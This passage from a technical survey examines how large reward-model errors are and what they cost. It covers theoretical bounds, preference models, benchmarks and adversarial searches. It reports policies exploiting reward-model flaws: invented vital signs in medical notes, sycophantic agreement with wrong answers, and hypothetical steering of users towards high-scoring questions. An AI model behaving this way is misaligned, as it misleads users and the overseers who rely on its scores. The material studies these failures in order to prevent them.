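Networks used in practice show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy, single-input function with values between about −1 and 2.1. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost seventy times as much. If the function were a reward, the 2ε argument would bound the loss from a single choice at 0.38. Mistaking the average error for the largest would give a bound of 0.0056.

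They also trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, in 8,640 runs with between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error again stayed well above the average. For networks with one input, the largest error seemed to stop falling as the samples increased, and the remaining errors came from spikes where there were no samples.

The theorem concerns the worst function in the class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical functions are as hard to learn. Human preferences may be much smoother than a network with the steepest possible spikes. Some other kinds of function are easy to recover everywhere. For instance, m exact samples determine any polynomial in one variable of degree less than m.

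However, smoothness alone does not help much when there are many inputs. Suppose a function has 15 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. A spike of height 0.1 then fits into a cube with sides of 0.2, and there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, such cubes. A learner with fewer samples than this cannot guarantee an error below 0.1. It would help to know that the reward depends on only a few combinations of the inputs or has some other simple form.

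As with the errors in earlier sections, a missed spike causes a loss only if it hides an excellent option or if the policy chooses an option that the spike makes worse than it seems.

### When the reward is almost linear

Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the 4,096 features of the seven-billion-parameter language model in the last section. If the reward were exactly linear in these features and people could report it without error, the answers to 4,096 suitable questions would determine it everywhere.

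A more realistic assumption is that some linear function is within ε of the true reward everywhere. An agent that knew this function and optimised it would lose at most 2ε on a single choice. But *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang, 2019) showed that an agent can need exponentially many trials to find a good policy even when such an approximation exists.

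Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reduce the argument to a search for a needle in a haystack. In a space with many dimensions, there is room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Give each action one of these directions as its features, and suppose that a single action has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. Then:

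1. Take the features of the rewarding action as the weights. The resulting linear function is 1 for that action and close to 0 for all others, so it is within a small ε of the true reward everywhere.
2. This holds whichever action is the rewarding one, so knowing that a good linear approximation exists does not help to find it.
3. Trying any other action gives 0 and rules out only that action. With k actions, the search takes (k + 1)/2 trials on average.

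The table applies their result to 4,096 features. It shows how many trials are needed in the hardest case, even without noise, to find an action within a given distance of the best.

| Tolerated loss | Trials needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| 2ε | at least 2 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 3ε | at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 5ε | at least 390 million |
| 10ε | at least 84 |
| slightly more than 183ε | at most about 35,000 |

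The last row comes from a positive result that holds for any set of features. With about 4d log log d well-chosen trials, a learner can fit a linear function whose error is at most ε(1 + √(2d)) everywhere, and optimising this function loses at most twice that error. The uniform error of a function that a learner can find can therefore be roughly √d times that of the best linear function, or 64 times here. The gap between 10ε and 183ε in the table is wide, so the exact factor for a given number of trials is less certain than its growth with √d.

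The √d factor arises because a least-squares fit predicts the reward of an untried action as a weighted sum of the rewards observed for other actions. Each observation can deviate from the best linear function by up to ε, and in the worst case all the deviations shift the prediction in the same direction. The prediction is then off by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the best choice of trials, that sum is at most √d.

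Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that such a choice always exists. This choice spreads the trials over actions whose features differ as much as possible. If the trials hardly vary in some direction, the weights can be much larger, and so can the error. Real training data come from responses that a model happened to produce, so they rarely resemble an optimal design. Computing such a design also requires a list of all possible actions, which nobody has when the actions are texts.

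Average error is again easier to control than uniform error. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if a learner trains on n random actions and faces new ones from the same distribution, its mean squared error is of the order of d/n + ε². The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the ε² term is not amplified.

In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), Van Roy and Dong reply to the negative result by arguing that the features in the hard example are uninformative, although they allow an accurate approximation. This is fair, since the features give no guidance on where to look. Features from a trained language model should be better, because responses with similar features tend to be similar in quality. But Lattimore and colleagues note that drawing the directions at random has a reasonable chance of producing the hard example.

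They also measure the difficulty for a particular set of features by λ, the largest factor by which a linear function's maximum over all actions can exceed its maximum over the tried ones, when the learner chooses the trials to keep this factor small. No learner with the same number of trials can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ), but any error above ε(1 + 2λ) is achievable.

### From choices to rewards

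So far, the learner has observed rewards directly. Reward models for language models usually learn from choices between two responses. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is R(A) − R(B).

The curve is steep near a gap of zero and almost flat for large gaps, where a person already chooses A nearly every time and cannot choose it much more often. In the flat part, a tiny error in the probability can correspond to a large error in the reward.

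| True gap | Probability of choosing A | Inferred gap if the probability is 0.001 too low or too high | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | −0.004 or 0.004 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 1.99 or 2.01 | 950 |
| 4 | 0.9820 | 3.94 or 4.06 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 5.66 or 6.52 | 40,500 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 6.62 or no limit | 298,000 |

At a gap of 6, an error of 0.001 in the probability produces an error of about 0.4 in the reward. At a gap of 8, the same error can push the estimated probability to 1, which is compatible with a gap of any size. The last column gives the number of times people would have to compare the two responses to reduce the typical random error in the gap to 0.1. This number grows roughly in proportion to exp(gap).

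A reward model can thus predict human choices almost perfectly and still be inaccurate about how much worse a very bad response is. This error matters when an action offers a modest benefit but carries a small risk of disaster, as in the earlier gamble with an option worth −50.

The same flattening appears in statistical guarantees. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is exactly linear in d known features and never exceeds M in absolute value. They fit it by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which picks the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Apart from a small correction, the typical error after n comparisons is at most a constant times

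(2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)) × √(d/n).

The factor in front is the reciprocal of the slope of the choice curve at a gap of M. For large M, raising M by 1 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 7.4. Asking people to rank several responses at once gives more information per prompt, but the bounds for rankings also contain an exponential factor.

The error in this bound is also an average: the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps over the pairs that people compared. It therefore limits the error elsewhere only as far as those pairs cover the relevant features. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions in which optimising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. With the pessimism described in the last section, the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

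Rare comparisons are a particular problem for maximum likelihood. If a response wins its only comparison, the most likely gap between it and the response it beat is the largest that the model allows, so it can easily end up with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting further comparisons between responses whose feature differences are poorly covered by the earlier data. This follows the same logic as an optimal choice of trials in the linear case.

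Choosing comparisons well can also avoid the exponential factor. Measuring a gap of 12 directly, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 16 million comparisons. Using five intermediate responses to divide it into six gaps of 2 reduces the total to about 34,000. With this approach, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the gap, provided that suitable intermediate responses exist and the Bradley-Terry model is right.

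*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm that removes the exponential dependence on the reward range for learners that collect comparisons as they go. Researchers had conjectured that this dependence might be unavoidable. According to the paper, all earlier guarantees for this kind of algorithm become vacuous once the range is moderately large, and large ranges are common because one response often clearly beats another.

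*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this line of work as adding a bonus for exploration and optimising preference regret, which measures the shortfall in how often people prefer the policy's responses. The improvement therefore requires people to judge new responses during training. The goal is a policy whose responses people prefer, and reaching it does not require a reward that is accurate everywhere.

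How well preference regret measures lost reward depends on the opponent. If people prefer a response to the best one 49 per cent of the time, its reward is only 0.04 lower. Against a poor opponent, whose reward is 6 below that of the best response, a loss of 1 in reward lowers the probability of winning by only 0.4 percentage points.

### A separate constant for every prompt

Choice probabilities between responses to the same prompt depend only on differences in reward, so they stay the same if we add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtract 20 from the reward of every response to another. A reward model trained on such comparisons can therefore have arbitrarily large uniform error, even with unlimited data.

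If each prompt is a separate task, this does no harm, because the policy chooses only between responses to the same prompt. But in an MDP, a constant added to the reward is harmless only if it is the same in every state, as explained in the section on reward errors.

Comparisons can miss a harmful difference between states. Suppose people compare the delivery robot's actions only within each state, and the learned reward is correct except that it is 2 too high in the ditch. The robot has only one action there, so no comparison can reveal the error. Under the learned reward, waiting in the ditch is worth 20 and the shortcut is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) = 11.8. The road is still worth 9, so the robot takes the shortcut.

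A chatbot in a long conversation is in a similar position if its answers influence what the user asks next. It could learn to steer users towards questions where the reward model happens to give high scores.

People can determine the constants by comparing whole sequences of actions instead of single ones, a case that Zhu and colleagues also analyse. If both sequences start in the same state, the only remaining unknown is a constant for each starting state, which the agent cannot influence. But judging whole conversations takes longer, and each judgement gives less information about which step was good or bad.

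### A wrong model of how people choose

The methods above also assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose. When it does not, the estimate can converge to the wrong reward, and more data only reduce the estimated uncertainty around that reward.

Suppose an answer reads slightly better than its rival, which raises its reward by 0.5, but contains a hidden mistake that lowers its reward by 3. The true gap between it and the rival is −2.5. Raters notice the mistake one time in five and otherwise judge by style, so they prefer the faulty answer with probability 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.076 = 0.513. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability corresponds to a gap of +0.05, so the reward model ranks the faulty answer first and overestimates the gap by 2.55. Collecting a million such comparisons would give a more precise estimate of 0.513 but would not reduce this error.

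Researchers have studied this problem mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are demonstrations. They usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the higher an action's value, the more likely people are to choose it. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, and for a single choice between two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Psychologists have documented many ways people deviate from it, such as by giving too much weight to the near future.

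Researchers disagree about whether a nearly correct model of people leads to a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are those in the data. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value.

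In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are rewarding, and the learner sees one choice, say 0.9. Under the standard model, the learner infers that the person likes high numbers. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001, who like low numbers, have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely to choose from a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval can be so small that the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. Seeing 0.9 is then strong evidence that the person likes low numbers, and the learner concludes the opposite.

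Hong and colleagues consider such quirks unlikely in practice, because they would have to occur at exactly the actions in the data. They prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it, provided the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of those parameters. Roughly, this condition means that an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises cannot become more likely again as the parameter rises further.

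The constants can make this guarantee weak. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and a person discounts by 0.98 while the learner assumes 0.99. Hong and colleagues' formula then gives an upper bound of 400 nats on the divergence, which is too loose to tell us anything useful about the reward.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. They also recorded landings by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. In every case, the error in the inferred reward fell as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour. But the learner had to infer only one number, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad, and a reward with thousands of parameters leaves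 more room for error.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, since a tiny reward and its negative are close together but have opposite optimal policies. They instead use a STARC distance, scaled to a maximum of 1. Their learner is given the person's exact policy, as if it had unlimited data, so all the remaining error comes from the wrong model.

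They prove that no model in which behaviour depends continuously on the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed behaviour may differ even slightly from the model's prediction. For example, a noisily rational person choosing between two actions, A and B, picks A 50.25 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than B. A deviation of half a percentage point lowers this to 49.75 per cent, so the learner infers that B is better.

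In this case the person would lose only 0.01 by getting B, although that is the most they could lose in this choice. The theorem is therefore less worrying for strong preferences than it first appears. It does cover rewards with large numerical values, but such rewards can still give all policies nearly equal value, for example after potential-based shaping.

Errors in the assumed discount factor can do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no guarantee below a distance of 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions affect the next state. The shaped reward from the earlier robot example, which added a potential of 50 on the delivery round, shows how this happens:

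| Discount factor | Reward | Road | Shortcut | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | true | 9.00 | 8.20 | road |
| 0.90 | shaped | 9.00 | 8.20 | road |
| 0.91 | true | 10.11 | 9.09 | road |
| 0.91 | shaped | 4.56 | 4.64 | shortcut |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 cannot distinguish the two rewards by watching the robot's owner. This does not matter if 0.90 is correct, but if the correct figure is 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels and the two rewards have different optimal actions. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect. Wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities cause the same kind of problem, whereas a wrong estimate of how noisy a person's choices are is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

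The two papers' results are easier to reconcile than they seem because they cover different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with enormous potentials, and acknowledge that restricting the set might avoid some of their negative results. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues restrict the set to rewards with a single unknown number. An engineer who can justify a strong restriction may therefore need only a roughly correct model of people, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

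Better models of people would reduce the error in the inferred reward. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the agent is rational infers that it does not want the larger reward, while a learner that knows the agent is short-sighted draws no conclusion about that reward.

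The model of people is hard to learn from the same data. In their longer study of these problems, Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a learner looking for the simplest joint explanation of someone's values and behaviour can always find degenerate solutions. For example, behaviour alone can never rule out that people want to do exactly what they do, including their mistakes.

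## How large the errors of reward models are in measurements

A reward model can in theory make large errors on responses outside its training data, but only experiments can show whether real reward models do. No experiment measures ε directly, because nobody can list all possible responses or observe their true rewards. Researchers instead compare the reward model with a standard they trust more, such as human judgments, answers that a program can check, or a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for the true reward.

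A single pair of responses can still give a lower bound on ε. Suppose response A is truly better than response B by g, but the model scores B at least as high. The errors on the two responses then differ by at least g, so at least one of them has magnitude g/2 or more. Similarly, if two responses have the same true reward but their scores differ by s, at least one of the errors has magnitude s/2 or more.

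Testing on samples cannot put an upper bound on ε. If a reward model makes no mistakes on 1,000 random cases, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases, but still does not know how large any failures would be.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The most common test uses prompts for which the correct response is known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for the model with the best average, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model.

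| Domain | What the reward model must recognise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | an answer that stays on the topic | 98.4 |
| Safety | when to comply with a request and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Factuality | an answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Ties | that several answers are equally correct | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | a correct solution | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | an answer that obeys a rule such as "do not use the letter u" | 66.3 |
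| Average | | 84.1 |

For about a third of the prompts with precise instructions, the model preferred a response that broke the rule, so ε is at least half the difference in worth between obeying the rule and breaking it. The benchmark cannot measure this difference in units of reward, because accuracy depends only on which response scores highest, not on whether a wrong response wins by 0.1 or by 10. The Ties domain also checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones.

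Average accuracy is still useful when optimisation is weak. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a language model on seven standard tests. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. This fits the coverage argument, since picking the best of 16 can increase the average error at most 16-fold.

Other benchmarks have predicted results less well. *RMB* (2024) found that rankings from the first version of RewardBench correlated poorly with how well reward models worked in alignment. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture personal preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO training results. The two benchmarks it was compared with did worse. These figures may come from only six reward models, since all of them are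 values that a ranking of six can produce. If so, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

### Rewording a text

A second kind of test changes the wording or format of a text without changing its meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such transformations to the first RewardBench, such as adding quotation marks, typing errors or spaces around punctuation, or paraphrasing the prompt and both responses. They tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially across models and transformations, often to below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two responses.

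In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to as low as 73 per cent. At that lowest accuracy, the reward model scored the boxed wrong solution higher than the correct one in about a quarter of the pairs. A policy that learned to box all its answers would do no harm, but the reward model's preference for boxes sometimes outweighed a wrong answer.

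Changing the text of a response can reveal an error in its score even when the true reward is unknown. If a score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when someone adds spaces around the punctuation, and the spaces do not matter, at least one of the scores is wrong by 0.2 or more. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores drastically but had little effect on accuracy. This inference is less reliable when a change affects quality, as typing errors do. Wu and colleagues therefore relied mainly on rankings, since a change to both responses should not alter which one is better.

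They also trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and a paraphrase of that response. The next table compares this model's accuracy with that of a model trained without the penalty.

| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary model, original text | Ordinary model, changed text | Penalised model, original text | Penalised model, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
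| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalised model was less accurate on the original text in all four parts, but more accurate on the changed text in three of them. An engineer who looked only at the original benchmark would therefore choose the unpenalised model, which is more fragile. When Wu and colleagues used both models to select responses, a language model acting as judge preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59 per cent of cases.

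*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later applied the same transformations to other reward models that its researchers built on the language models Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

### Searching for bad responses with high scores

A search can find larger errors than rewording tests because it adapts to the reward model being tested, whereas researchers choose the rewordings in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. They counted a search as successful if the target scored the response above an ordinary one while the judges considered it worse.

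For comparison, they also continued ordinary training against each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows the success rates for three reward models that ranked near the top of the first RewardBench.

| Reward model | Prolonged ordinary training, human judges | Trained search, human judges | Trained search, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Trained search, Llama 405B as judge |
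|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Some of the bad responses only repeated the prompt, contained nonsense in the middle of a long text or lacked punctuation. Four people judged 50 samples for each method, so most of the human figures have a standard error of about five percentage points.

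Bukharin and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the training data for smaller proxy models, and scaled all scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each of 128 test prompts, their search found a response that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

The proxy's error on these responses is therefore at least 1.96 standard deviations, while its average error on ordinary responses is zero. Shifting all the proxy's scores by the best constant still leaves ε at 0.98 or more. The bound of 2ε on the loss from a single choice is then at least 1.96 standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed, this is the difference between a typical response and one among the worst 2.5 per cent.

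Prolonged ordinary training met the same strict criterion on only 1.3 per cent of the test prompts. Bukharin and colleagues note that the resulting responses were often good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. So the uniform error over all possible texts can be much larger than the error over the texts that ordinary training reaches. How hard the policy searches determines which of these errors matters.

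Training can remove the errors that a search finds. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with a better response, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. The model had become much more robust, but its accuracy on the first RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent.

A failed search does not establish an upper bound on ε, because another method may succeed. This search relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it can miss errors they share.

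The same experiments help assess pessimistic methods that lower a response's reward when several reward models disagree about it. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses from the trained search. Disagreement can therefore warn of extreme failures, but penalising it may mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary responses.

According to the review by Hahami and colleagues, combining reward models pessimistically reduced the exploitation of their errors in earlier experiments, but using the lowest score can work worse than using the average when the models are too few or too similar.

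Language models used as judges can also miss the errors they are meant to detect. On the Llama-Nemotron reward model, human judges confirmed 83 per cent of the search's successes, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the language models had to meet a stricter rule, preferring the same response in both orders of presentation. But DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 per cent under this rule. Llama 405B and the reward model belong to the same family, so they may have similar weaknesses. Evaluating a policy with a model related to its reward model could therefore hide the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

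### True quality as optimisation increases

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of optimisation against a proxy. They trained policies on proxy reward models and measured true quality with a fixed gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined, while the proxy reward kept rising.

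A simple model accounts for the square root. Suppose that the proxy and gold scores of the starting policy's responses are jointly normally distributed, and that r is their correlation. If training with a KL penalty moves the policy a divergence of K away, then, in standard deviations:

- the average proxy score rises by √(2K);
- the average gold score rises by r√(2K).

With r = 0.8 and K = 8 nats, the proxy score rises by 4 and the gold score by 3.2. The gold score never declines in this model, however long training continues. The decline in the experiment therefore means that the relation between the two scores changes among the responses that strong optimisation reaches. An engineer who knew only the correlation among ordinary responses would have predicted that the gold score would keep rising.

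The gap between the two scores also gives a lower bound on ε. In the minimax-regret experiment by Wang and colleagues, by the method's best point, the training reward had risen 1.10 more than the judging model's score. If the two models use the same scale, the average error grew by 1.10 during training, so ε is at least half that amount, 0.55.

Later work has found the same rise and fall with other methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning, DPO and the selection of responses after training. The survey adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence between proxy and true reward, but less with each round.

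Larger reward models do better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that policies trained on larger proxies achieve higher gold scores. It also cites a comparison of methods like DPO, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters was less affected by over-optimisation than one with 1 billion. Policy size made little difference in Gao's experiment, which tested only two sizes.

Gold models make such experiments affordable, but they are also reward models. The results therefore measure how much two reward models differ and do not capture any error that both models share.

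### Cases where optimisation helped

Optimising an imperfect reward often improves true quality, at least at first. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a language model with eight billion parameters on 17 different reward models, then tested it on nine tasks scored independently of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO, and the better runs reached about 60. The best run beat the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data.

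The reward models behind these good results scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but these differences in accuracy had little effect on the trained policies. A reward model that often fails to identify the best of four responses can therefore be good enough for training. This is consistent with the theory, in which only errors that affect the choice between policies cause a loss.

Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results show that training can improve a policy substantially, but not that the improvement would continue without limit. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or when their training prompts differed. In such cases, even a reward model near the top of the benchmark often failed to help.

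Wu and colleagues also found improvements when they used reward models to select the best of 64 responses, and when they trained the language model on the selected responses. A judging model rated the results above the original model's responses in 60 to 80 per cent of cases.

When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on the reward models they had corrected with the search, the policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold model, the highest quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality fell later. The method required about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

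### Correcting a judge on the right examples

An engineer who can afford only a few expert labels has to choose which responses the experts see. Dandapanthula and colleagues studied this choice using notes that a language model wrote from doctor-patient conversations. Another language model, the judge, scored each note for completeness. It gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, and did not penalise notes in which they were made up.

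The researchers gave eight labelled notes to a stronger language model, which used them to rewrite the judge's scoring rules. In one condition, the eight notes were typical outputs of the untrained model. In the other, they came from the envelope distribution, which favours outputs that an optimised policy might produce. The researchers then trained the note-writing model against each corrected judge with three random seeds. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the notes from 0 to 1 and identified invented findings.

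| Note-writing model | Average quality | Notes with at least three invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained on the judge corrected with typical notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Trained on the judge corrected with envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% |

After 128 training updates, the two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.049 to 0.150. By then, the original judge's completeness scores had risen for both models' notes, so those scores did not reveal the invented findings.

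The failure is easy to miss in a small sample. If 1.6 per cent of typical notes contain at least three invented vital signs, a random sample of eight notes has an 88 per cent chance of including none of them. The envelope labels mainly prevented harm, since average quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The quality scores also came from a language model, and physicians might have rated the notes differently.

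The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A language model answered 58 trivia questions after the user endorsed a wrong answer to each. It could give only the correct answer, which had a true reward of 0, or the user's answer, which had a true reward of −1. The researchers instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user.

The untrained model chose the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. Optimising it against the judge with a strength of β = 4 raised this to 37.7 per cent. This could happen only if the judge scored the wrong answer above the correct one on some questions. On those questions, its errors on the two answers differ by more than 1, so ε is greater than 0.5. The bound of 2ε is then larger than the full range of the true rewards, so it places no useful limit on the loss.

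The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true reward for each labelled answer. After 256 draws from the untrained model's answers, the optimised model still chose the wrong answer more than 33 per cent of the time, because 97 per cent of the draws were correct. After 256 draws from the envelope, it chose the wrong answer 2.1 per cent of the time, less often than before training.

Another option is to label the outputs of a policy optimised against the uncorrected judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the envelope's extra weight on rarer outputs is necessary when the judge overrates different bad outputs by different amounts. Without that weight, the most overrated outputs can crowd out the rest.

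The sycophancy experiment uses a deliberately biased judge, so it does not show how common such biases are, but it does illustrate the work needed to obtain an upper bound on ε. There were only 116 possible answers, and labelling them all reduced the error to zero everywhere. This took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untrained model.
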